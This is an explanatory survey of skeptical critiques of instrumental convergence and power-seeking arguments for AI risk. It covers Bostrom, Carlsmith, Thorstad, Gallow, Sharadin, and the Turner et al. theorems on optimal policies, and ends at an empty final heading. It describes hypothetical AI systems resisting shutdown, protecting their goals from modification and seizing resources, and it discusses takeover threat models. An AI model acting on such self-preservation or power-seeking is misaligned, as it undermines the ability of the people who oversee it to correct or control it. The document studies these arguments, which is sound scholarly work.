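# Skeptics' Critiques of Overstated Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence Results

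## What instrumental convergence says and where the theorems come in

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals worth pursuing. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. The system could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs, although its goal has nothing to do with money. A system built to cure a disease or win at chess could use money too.

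The claim matters to people who study AI risk because it would let them predict something about an AI system from very little information. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that drivers have all sorts of destinations but nearly all of them stop for fuel. If survival, resources and influence are similarly useful for goals in general, an observer who has no idea what a capable AI system ultimately wants can still guess that it will want those. The guess is uncomfortable because humans need resources too and would like to be able to switch the system off. Several researchers have tried to turn this reasoning into theorems, but a number of philosophers think the theorems prove much less than the argument for risk requires.

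### The lists of convergent means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew up the first influential list. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings the following year, predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would try to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and act like rational economic agents. They would also protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and would acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

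*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short conference presentation, argues mostly from the example of a chess-playing robot. Being switched off would stop the robot from playing chess, so it would judge that outcome very bad and will act to prevent it. More matter, energy and computing time would let it play more or better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

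The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining any of several things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Much of the later dispute is about whether this claim about what agents will do follows from the claim about what is useful to them.

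Bostrom lists five instrumental goals. Self-preservation lets an agent keep working toward its final goals. Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals, matters because an agent whose goals have changed will stop working toward the old ones. Cognitive enhancement improves decisions, better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants, and resources are useful for nearly any project. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. For example, an agent that has to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra matter to recheck that there are 32.

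Bostrom notes exceptions to several of the five instrumental goals. An agent might change its own final goals so that trading partners can trust its promises, and an agent with access to good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because people don't have a drive to fill in tax returns even though filing them is useful. The same five goals reappear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the version most later writers cite.

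Neither list has a separate entry for power. Later writers used it as a heading for the other items, reasoning that survival, money, knowledge and intelligence are all ways of being able to get what one wants. This was a natural step, but it brought "power" into the debate as an umbrella term, so proving theorems about it required deciding what to measure.

### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligent system might care about nothing except the decimal places of pi. If he is right, convergence is more worrying, because intelligence need not bring good final goals with it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such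 a man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

The thesis is a claim about what is possible and doesn't address which goals are likely. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Bales and colleagues report that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reject even the claim about possibility if "intelligence" includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their own goals.

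### The vocabulary of the theorems

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. For example, a worker leaving the office can walk home or to the high street, and from the high street can go on to a café or a cinema. Home, the café and the cinema are terminal states, meaning that a worker who reaches one stays there forever. In AI papers, a terminal state often represents shutdown.

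A reward function assigns a reward to each state. For example, home might give 1 per turn, the café 2, and the other places nothing. A policy specifies an action for every state, such as going from the office to the high street and from the high street to the café. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible under a given reward function.

What counts as "most" depends on the discount rate, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward one turn away is multiplied by γ, a reward two turns away by γ², and so on. With γ at 0.9, going home is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on forever, which adds up to 9. The café takes one turn longer to reach but gives twice the reward per turn, for a total of 16.2, so the optimal policy is to head for the high street. With γ at 0.4, the totals are about 0.67 for home and 0.53 for the café, so the optimal policy is to go home.

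When outcomes depend on chance, theorists use expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of a choice is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For example, seeing the film might be worth 3 to the worker, finding it sold out 0, and going to the café 2. If the worker has an even chance of getting a ticket, the cinema has an expected utility of 1.5, so the café is the better choice.

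Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to maximise expected utility, because any other way of choosing leaves them open to losses. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. The philosopher Christian Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments, but his paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still assumes expected-utility maximisation because it is the standard account of how to choose means to an end. Critics and defenders mostly grant the assumption for the sake of argument.

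An onlooker who knows the map of the town and knows that the worker is patient, but doesn't know which place the worker likes best, should guess that the worker will take the high street, because two of the three places to stay lie beyond it. The best-known theorems make this kind of guess precise for far more complicated maps. The guess assumes that the café, the cinema and home are equally likely to be the worker's favourite. An onlooker who knew that the worker had children might think home more likely.

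### Four formal papers

Before the theorems, the two sides argued mostly from intuition. Some readers found Omohundro's drives obvious, while others thought the whole worry came from projecting human ambition onto machines. Four papers were attempts to improve on these arguments with proofs.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled an agent that spends resources across separate regions of a universe, and argued that it will generally seize resources from regions it cares nothing about. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, usually cited by its publication year, 2021) proved that in decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions, in a technical sense of "most", make it optimal to keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the reasoning beyond optimal policies to decision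 procedures that can be directed at different outcomes by changing their parameters. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) asked whether similar results hold for agents whose goals result from training.

Tarsney thinks all this work shares a weakness, because a result that relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of both. This criticism is fair, but Tarsney also describes the theorems as assuming an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time, which does not fit Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their agent values only the final state of its universe. Their theorem relies on other restrictive assumptions, for example that the universe is divided into independent regions.

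### The argument for catastrophe

Instrumental convergence does not by itself imply that AI will harm anyone. The fullest argument from convergence to harm comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives them the short names used below and points out that the third and fourth are the ones usually defended by appealing to convergence.

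| Premise | What it claims | Does it lean on instrumental convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans | No |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | No |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy | Yes: it is hard to find useful goals that power would not serve |
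| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (over $1 trillion of damage, say) | Yes: power helps with many goals |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Indirectly, through how much power the systems seek |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | No |

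Each of Carlsmith's six premises is conditional on those before it, so the overall probability is the product of their probabilities. Carlsmith first put it at about 5 per cent and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Thorstad restates the premises without the conditions.

Carlsmith relies on a narrower version of convergence than Bostrom's. It covers only advanced systems that already plan in pursuit of objectives their designers did not intend. Carlsmith holds that we should expect such systems, by default, to seek unintended power as well, but treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, an AI system running an electrical grid might scheme to favour one town over another and never consider plans that involve gaining power. Carlsmith lists this step among the places where the report's abstractions are most likely to mislead. In a March 2022 talk,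 Carlsmith put the hypothesis more bluntly, saying that misaligned behaviour on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking on the same inputs, and flagged it as open to question before moving on.

Carlsmith's argument relies little on the theorems. Carlsmith defends convergence informally, on the ground that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", and cites Turner and colleagues in a footnote as a formal version of a similar argument. If their theorem turned out to be irrelevant to real AI systems, Carlsmith's argument would keep all its premises, but the case for convergence would rest on the informal defence alone.

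### The critics, the defender and what is in dispute

David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish convergence in the strong form that the six premises need. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University, uses decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would do, and criticizes Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent, but doubts that power is one of them. Researchers in the field, including Turner, have also objected, mainly to how others have interpreted the theorems. Tarsney, by contrast, tries to partly vindicate the premise that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but does not defend the rest of the argument for catastrophe.

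How much the critiques matter depends first on whose claims they refute. Turner and colleagues proved results about optimal policies in finite models, Bostrom offered a philosophical generalisation, Carlsmith built an argument with probabilities attached, and popular writers have restated all three more strongly. An objection can therefore refute a retelling without refuting the original. It also matters whether the critiques represent their targets accurately and whether their own reasoning is sound.

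## Useful for a goal, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Bostrom argues that because resources and survival would help with many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates this into two claims and adds a stronger third, that agents are likely to pursue these things to the point of catastrophe. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs this third claim. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also splits Bostrom's thesis in two, and the parts roughly match Thorstad's first two claims.

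| Thorstad's name | What it claims | Gallow's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Having certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations | Convergent instrumental value: power, resources and so on would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things | Instrumental convergence: it would probably be rational for a superintelligent agent to pursue them |
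| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | None |

Gallow's second thesis is about what it would be rational for an agent to do, while Goal Pursuit is about what agents would actually do. The two coincide for the agents Gallow considers, because those agents always act rationally.

Writers on AI risk often use "instrumental convergence" to mean only the weakest claim, that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Thorstad points out that Bales and colleagues define it this way, and that several other philosophers do much the same. Bostrom's version also includes a prediction about behaviour, so a reader who knows the term from him can easily take evidence that power is useful as evidence that AI systems will seek it.

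### From useful to pursued

Goal Realization is the easiest of the three to accept, and on some definitions of power it is trivial. Gallow says that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then more of it would always be useful. But birthday candles would be useful in the same sense if having them required no sacrifice, and nobody expects superintelligent robots to collect them. If power means having more options, Gallow thinks the claim is less clearly true, since more options take longer to choose from and may make other people resentful.

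Goal Pursuit needs a further argument. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Whether to pursue something depends on the drawbacks of trying, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and what else the agent could do instead.

A small calculation shows that this gap exists even for an agent with a single goal and no scruples. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of achieving its goal by working on it directly, and would have a 90 per cent chance if it already had a fortune. But an attempt to get the fortune has only a 10 per cent chance of success, and a failed attempt leaves so little time that the chance of achieving the goal falls to 20 per cent. Going after the fortune first then gives the agent a 27 per cent chance overall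 (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), so it does better to work on the goal directly.

In Thorstad's example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Goal Pursuit therefore depends on what else an agent cares about, which we cannot infer from the usefulness of money.

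The bank robbery example does not show that artificial agents will have scruples like Thorstad's. Carlsmith considers the objection that most humans don't seem very hungry for power, and attributes this partly to ethics and partly to circumstances. People have roughly the same abilities as their peers, and laws and social pressure limit what they can gain by grabbing things. An AI system might lack all of these restraints, but whether it does depends on how people train and deploy it.

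Gallow thinks the phrase "will be incentivised" hides the gap between the first two claims. People say that a superintelligent agent will be incentivised to acquire resources, and infer that it probably will acquire them. The phrase could mean that the agent would benefit from having the resources, or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone relies on a bold claim but retreats to a safer one when challenged.

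The charge does not fit Carlsmith's most careful statement. Carlsmith predicts power-seeking by default when a system plans in pursuit of a problematic objective, seeking power would promote that objective, and the system's model of the world lets it recognise this. The prediction depends on the value of *seeking* power, so it already allows for the costs and risks of the attempt. But Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting that seeking power would promote the objective is that power is extremely useful, which on its own supports only the claim about having power.

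### Whether power would be cheap

One reply to Gallow is that a superintelligent agent could gain power with much less effort than people can. Gallow reports hearing this in conversation, and Carlsmith's report contains a version of it. Most people have little reason to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but they would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If people forgo power largely because getting it takes so much effort, then a system that could get it as easily as crossing the street might well do so.

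Gallow answers that a cost is something you don't want, so anyone who says that power would cost a superintelligent agent little is assuming something about what the agent wants. People who accept orthogonality should be wary of making such assumptions without empirical evidence. For example, an agent that wanted above all to leave its surroundings undisturbed might consider even the walk across the street a large cost.

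This is right about some drawbacks, but greater ability also improves the odds of success, whatever the agent wants. In the calculation above, an agent with the same goal but enough skill to get the fortune nine times out of ten would have an 83 per cent chance of achieving that goal by going after the fortune first, compared with 50 per cent by working directly.

Greater ability may also make the direct route more likely to succeed, though. Suppose the more skilled agent could achieve its goal 95 per cent of the time without a fortune and 99 per cent of the time with one. Seeking the fortune first would then give it about a 91 per cent chance of achieving the goal, so it should again start on the goal straight away. More capable agents can get power more easily but may also need it less, and which effect is larger depends on the goal and the situation. Gallow's argument doesn't depend much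 on his answer, because he tests the claim about pursuit directly in his formal work.

### How far, and how many

Even if many agents would pursue power, they might not pursue very much of it. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people seriously harm others in pursuit of great power, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. Anyone arguing from convergence to catastrophe therefore has to show that artificial agents would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

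Thorstad concludes that the argument for risk requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a claim about both how far agents would go and how wide a range of agents would go that far. Carlsmith's argument does require a claim about each, but at different steps.

Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment depends on whether power would serve most of the goals that a useful system might have. However, the power-seeking in this premise can be minor. Carlsmith mentions a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains amenable to human instruction.

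The next premise, that power-seeking will actually occur, requires serious harm but is much less broad. Thorstad restates it as the claim that "some such misaligned systems" will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Carlsmith's full wording allows several systems to cause the damage collectively.

The premise about disempowerment requires power-seeking on a catastrophic scale, but only "in aggregate". Carlsmith thinks many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe for which no single system was responsible. Chimpanzees, for example, are at the mercy of humans even though no single human rules the world. Carlsmith does not claim in any of the premises that a wide range of intelligent agents would each seek power to the point of catastrophe.

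Thorstad's "a wide range" may refer to the systems people will build rather than to most possible minds. In his reconstruction of the usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the first premise is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and the breadth of the conclusion comes from that premise. This reading brings Thorstad closer to Carlsmith, but "a wide range" is still a stronger claim than "some".

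The difference could matter a lot if people deploy many systems. If each of 1,000 systems independently had one chance in 1,000 of seeking power in a dangerous way, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent, even though a typical system would be harmless. Real systems would not be independent, because copies of the same model would share most of their dispositions and, as Carlsmith notes, the difficulty of alignment would affect many developers at once. But Carlsmith also expects developers to differ in caution, so the risk of some failure grows with the number of developers.

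If Carlsmith's premise that power-seeking will occur requires only some systems to seek power, refuting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not refute it. A defender of the premise still needs a reason to expect even a few such systems. Instrumental convergence was supposed to provide that reason without requiring knowledge of the systems' goals. Without it, the defender has to look at how particular systems behave and how people train them.

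The weaker premise also makes it harder to argue that AI would disempower humans. A lone power-seeking system would face opposition from humans and perhaps from other AI systems. Carlsmith stresses that a system could seek power and fail to get it. It might be unable to hide its activities, or lack the money, computing resources or automated factories it would need.

Carlsmith considers humanity's position tenuous if basically all of the most capable systems seek power and also drive most scientific and economic growth. This scenario is much closer to Thorstad's "wide range". So a defender who starts from a few dangerous systems has to explain how they would win, while one who says that power-seeking will be common needs the stronger argument that Thorstad asks for.

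How broad a premise an argument needs also depends on its conclusion. To call catastrophe the default outcome without knowing a superintelligence's goals, Bostrom needs a premise nearly as broad as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith could support his first estimate, a risk of about 5 per cent, with a much narrower one. Thorstad's requirement is therefore fair for Bostrom's argument but too strong for Carlsmith's.

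### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin examines the more basic claim that acquiring resources helps with a goal at all. Sharadin argues that we cannot assess this claim without a theory of what it is for an action to promote a goal, and that intuition is not good enough when the conclusion might lead governments to restrict AI development.

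Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument in two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goals a superintelligent agent might have. Together they imply that almost any such agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Even if both were true, the argument would not establish Goal Pursuit, because an agent can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. Sharadin thinks reasons of this kind would usually be extremely weak, but sets their strength aside.

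#### Making a goal more likely

On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some baseline. Opening an umbrella in the rain promotes staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the chance of success when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. But sometimes it does, as when a job applicant will get the post only by not pestering the department.

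Another possible baseline is the chance of success just before the agent acts. Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, a 75 per cent chance if he publishes sporadically, and almost no chance if he publishes nothing. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure beforehand is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower that to 75 per cent, so on this account it would work against his getting tenure. Sharadin finds that absurd, since publishing sporadically gives Artie a far better chance than publishing nothing.

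Sharadin's remedy, developed in earlier work with the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, is to turn every claim about promotion into a comparison. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B),

which means that the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent does A than if it does B. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

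Reasons then become comparative too, and Sharadin thinks this makes Bostrom's argument less worrying. For almost any goal a man called Brett might have, cooking and eating people is more likely to achieve it than cooking and eating poison. But this gives nobody a reason to avoid Brett unless he is likely to face a choice between just those two meals.

Sharadin applies the same test to resources. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal by acquiring extreme resources than by acquiring none. But that is dangerous only when the agent has no third option, and people could supply one by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. It would be much more worrying if extreme resources were also better than moderate ones for almost any goal, but Sharadin says this is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone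 who wants to belong to the middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

These examples show that the claim fails for some goals, but Bostrom made it only for a wide range of goals. Sharadin also overstates the case by saying that extreme resources do better than moderate ones only if a goal requires them. By Sharadin's own formula, extreme resources do better if they make success even slightly more likely. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips does not require a planet's worth of matter, but it might become a little surer of success by using the matter to recheck its count. The gum is different because the buyer wants it now and would waste time by amassing a fortune first. We cannot tell from a few examples which kind of goal is more common.

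#### Making the world fit a goal

The other account Sharadin considers is based on fit. A goal represents the world as being a certain way, and an action promotes the goal if it makes the world match that representation more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99 per cent of them fits the goal better than one in which it has counted half. Unlike the probabilistic account, this account allows an agent to promote a goal it cannot possibly achieve, because the agent can still bring the world closer to what it wants.

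Extreme resources do not generally improve the fit between the world and a goal. Having a million and one dollars rather than a million does not make the world more like one in which the buyer has the gum. Sharadin argues that acquiring resources does not promote a goal in this sense unless the goal is itself about resources.

The fit-based account supports Sharadin's argument too easily. Filling a car's tank before a long journey is plainly useful, even though it does not in itself make the world look more like one in which the driver has arrived. Sharadin grants that extra resources could make a complete count of the sand more likely. He replies that treating this as promotion leads back to the probabilistic account and its comparisons. Defenders of fit usually add probabilities to their account for much the same reason. The case against Bostrom therefore rests mainly on those comparisons.

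#### Open-ended goals and possible replies

Bostrom's examples are often open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources would always seem to help. Sharadin answers that Bostrom has not shown that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals. Sharadin adds that even when having extreme resources would be better than having moderate ones, trying to get them may be worse, because the attempt is harder and can fail more disastrously. As in Gallow's example of the billionaire, greater ability could narrow this gap between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing.

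A defender of convergence could also use expected-utility theory instead of a theory of promotion, comparing each option with all the others to identify the best one. This would meet Sharadin's demand for a principled account, but it would not show that acquiring extreme resources is best for almost any goal. Which option is best would still depend on the goal and the alternatives.

Sharadin's objection seems to have drawn no published reply. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed no citations of the paper in the first months after adding it in August 2024, though that is too early to tell much. An older paper, *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017), defends the probabilistic account against Sharadin and two other philosophers, but that dispute is about desires that are certain to come true. Sharadin also mentions a rival probabilistic account by Luke Elson, which avoids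 the problems with baselines without comparing actions in pairs. Sharadin thinks this account would also undermine Bostrom's argument, because pursuing extreme resources will seldom outrank everything else an agent could do.

Sharadin's objection is a smaller problem for Carlsmith's argument than for Bostrom's. Sharadin agrees that agents with certain goals could be very dangerous, and denies only that agents would have reasons to do dangerous things almost regardless of their goals. If a few deployed systems with open-ended goals are enough to make Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking true, the objection does not count against that premise.

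## What Turner and colleagues proved about power and "most" reward functions

The paperclip and gum examples show that extra resources help with some goals and not with others, but they can't show which kind of goal is more common. Turner and colleagues took an environment with a known map and considered all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to its states. They proved that, under certain conditions, at least half of those assignments make it optimal to keep options open.

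A six-state environment is enough to illustrate the reasoning. From the start, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hallway. From the hallway it must enter one of three rooms, A, B or C, where it stays forever.

### Visit distributions and formal power

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options by how much time it could spend in each state. A discounted visit distribution lists the time spent in each state, with each turn counting γ times as much as the turn before. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent goes through the hallway to room A and stays there. The entry for the start is 1, the entry for the hallway is 0.9, and the entry for room A is 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 and so on, which adds up to 8.1. All other entries are 0. If chance affects where the agent goes, each entry is an average over the possible paths, weighted by their probabilities.

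The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. If room A gives a reward of 1 per turn and every other state gives 0, going to room A has a value of 8.1. The agent's options at a state are all the visit distributions it could produce from there. It has three options in the hallway, one for each room, but only one after shutting down.

For power, the paper adopts a common philosophical view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V*(s, γ) for the most an agent could collect from state s under a reward function R. The formal power of s is then

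POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next, so it reflects no control over the future. The remaining sum covers all future turns and usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Those turns have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, or γ / (1 − γ). Dividing by this weight turns the sum into an average reward per turn.

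Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After shutting down, the agent has no choices, so its reward averages 1/2 per turn. In the hallway, it can pick the best of three rooms, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. The hallway's formal power is therefore 3/4 and shutdown's is 1/2, at any discount rate.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the highest formal power in the environment. Since nobody knows the right distribution of goals for future AI systems, Turner and colleagues wanted a result that does not rely on choosing one.

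### What "most" means

They solved this by starting from any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the four places where the agent can end up have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be arranged in 24 ways. A very patient agent gives almost no weight to the reward from its single turn in the hallway, so it goes wherever the 4 is. The 4 is on shutdown in 6 of the arrangements and in one of the rooms in the other 18.

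Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that something holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the opposite. They compare this to a vote within each orbit. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which can be rearranged in the same way.

The proof works by swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A in any arrangement that makes shutdown best. The best reward is then in room A, so the agent should enter the hallway. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour the hallway as favour shutdown.

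A single swap guarantees only that the share is at least half, although the true share here is three-quarters. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli show that more available swaps raise the guarantee. In the 2021 paper's main example, which also has three places to settle besides shutdown, the additional swaps raise it to three-quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

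The result counts reward functions and does not predict what any particular agent will do. An agent whose reward function puts the 4 on shutdown will shut down, even though 18 rearrangements of its rewards would have sent it into the hallway. The count also weights every arrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and they later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

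### The two main theorems

Both theorems require one set of options to contain a copy of another. This means that swapping the labels of certain pairs of states turns every visit distribution in the smaller set into one that exactly matches a distribution in the larger set.

Suppose the start also led to a second hallway with only one room, D, at the end. If we relabel the second hallway as the first and room D as room A, the trip to D becomes identical to the trip to A. The first hallway's options therefore contain a copy of the second's.

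The first theorem concerns a choice between two actions, a and b, where the options after a contain a copy of the options after b. It has two parts, and both hold at every discount rate:

- For most reward functions, a leads to at least as much formal power as b, provided that the agent cannot return to its present state after choosing b.
- For most reward functions, a is optimal at least as often as b, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by choosing one of those two actions now, or an action with exactly the same effects.

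The choice between the two hallways meets both conditions. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gives the example of someone who needs groceries and can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. Ending the friendship closes off some options and opens no new ones. Turner also calls the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because one part of the map has to fit exactly into another.

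The choice between shutdown and the hallway does not meet this condition. With γ at 0.9, an agent that shuts down gives shutdown an entry of 9. An agent that goes to a room first spends a turn in the hallway, so the room's entry is only 8.1, and relabelling cannot change one value into the other.

The second theorem avoids this problem by considering only agents that maximise their average reward per turn over an endless future. Short stops don't affect that average, which depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, such as settling in one state or going round a loop. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with patterns outside the two sets that could be best for some reward function. Then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one.

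It follows that if an agent could settle in several different states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid settling in any particular one. A robot might still pass through an ordinary state on its way to another, but it cannot leave shutdown, so if settling elsewhere is optimal, it must avoid shutdown altogether. This corollary is the result that applies to the hallway example.

### Why patience matters

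The restriction to perfectly patient agents matters because the theorems concern every orbit, and in some orbits a less patient agent should usually shut down. On average, though, the hallway is optimal at least as often as shutdown, however patient the agent is. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4, which falls from 50 per cent for an agent that cares only about the next turn to 25 per cent for a perfectly patient one.

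If γ is 0.5 and the six states have the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 in some order, shutdown is optimal in 396 of the 720 arrangements, or 55 per cent. To reach a room the agent has to spend a turn in the hallway, so it does badly if either the hallway or the best room is much worse than shutdown. The same result holds for any γ below 1 if the rewards are spread far enough apart.

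Conversely, for any fixed set of different rewards, a sufficiently patient agent will favour the hallway in three-quarters of the arrangements. How patient it must be depends on the rewards. Turner and colleagues prove the limiting case and leave to future work how optimal choices behave when γ is only close to 1.

### When the powerful option is a detour

Turner first announced the result without these qualifications, claiming in the original version of a 2019 post on the discussion forum LessWrong that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, and Rohin Shah, a co-author of the published paper, pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the results. Turner quickly amended the post, and about a year later rewrote it around conditions under which the claim holds. The title, which once contained the word "Provably", is now *Seeking Power is Often Convergently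 Instrumental in MDPs* (MDPs are Markov decision processes). In a note added in 2023, Turner called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment".

The rewrite includes a counterexample in which an impatient agent usually does better to take a dead end than a path with more choices. The published paper has a counterexample for patient agents. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach two terminal states. The other leads to a state from which it can reach those two and a third, but the first two take longer to reach this way. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the second action leads to more formal power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the third terminal state is the best.

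On AXRP, Turner compares this to being able to teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending a turn on an upgrade that adds the last spot would increase your power, but for most destinations it is better to teleport right away. The two theorems therefore do not imply that optimal agents generally maximise formal power, and Turner says so in the interview.

### Ofer's objections

Ofer, a commenter who reported spending more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, raised technical objections on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2021 Ofer complained that readers had to work through about 19 definitions and still would not find a simple description of the environments to which the main claim applied. Turner rejected much of the criticism but agreed that the paper should state the general principle.

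The final version considers a choice between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for most reward functions the action with the larger set is optimal at least as often and leads to at least as much formal power.

#### Streets and vases

Ofer's counterexample is a one-way street. In a version with five places in a row, the agent can stay where it is or move forward, but can never go back, and the last place represents shutdown. Staying at the first place preserves all the agent's options. But if the five rewards are all different, a patient agent should stay there only if the first place has the highest reward, which is true in one fifth of the possible orderings. In the rest, it should move on to a state with less formal power.

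Turner replied that for most reward functions the agent should still end up somewhere other than the last place. Both are right, because the second theorem is about where agents end up and implies little about the steps they take to get there. The final version includes a warning about this.

An earlier draft also suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase. Ofer pointed out that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a matching one that favours a broken vase. Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking it immediately, because an agent that leaves the vase alone can still break it later. The published sentence includes "immediately".

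#### Loops and reversible actions

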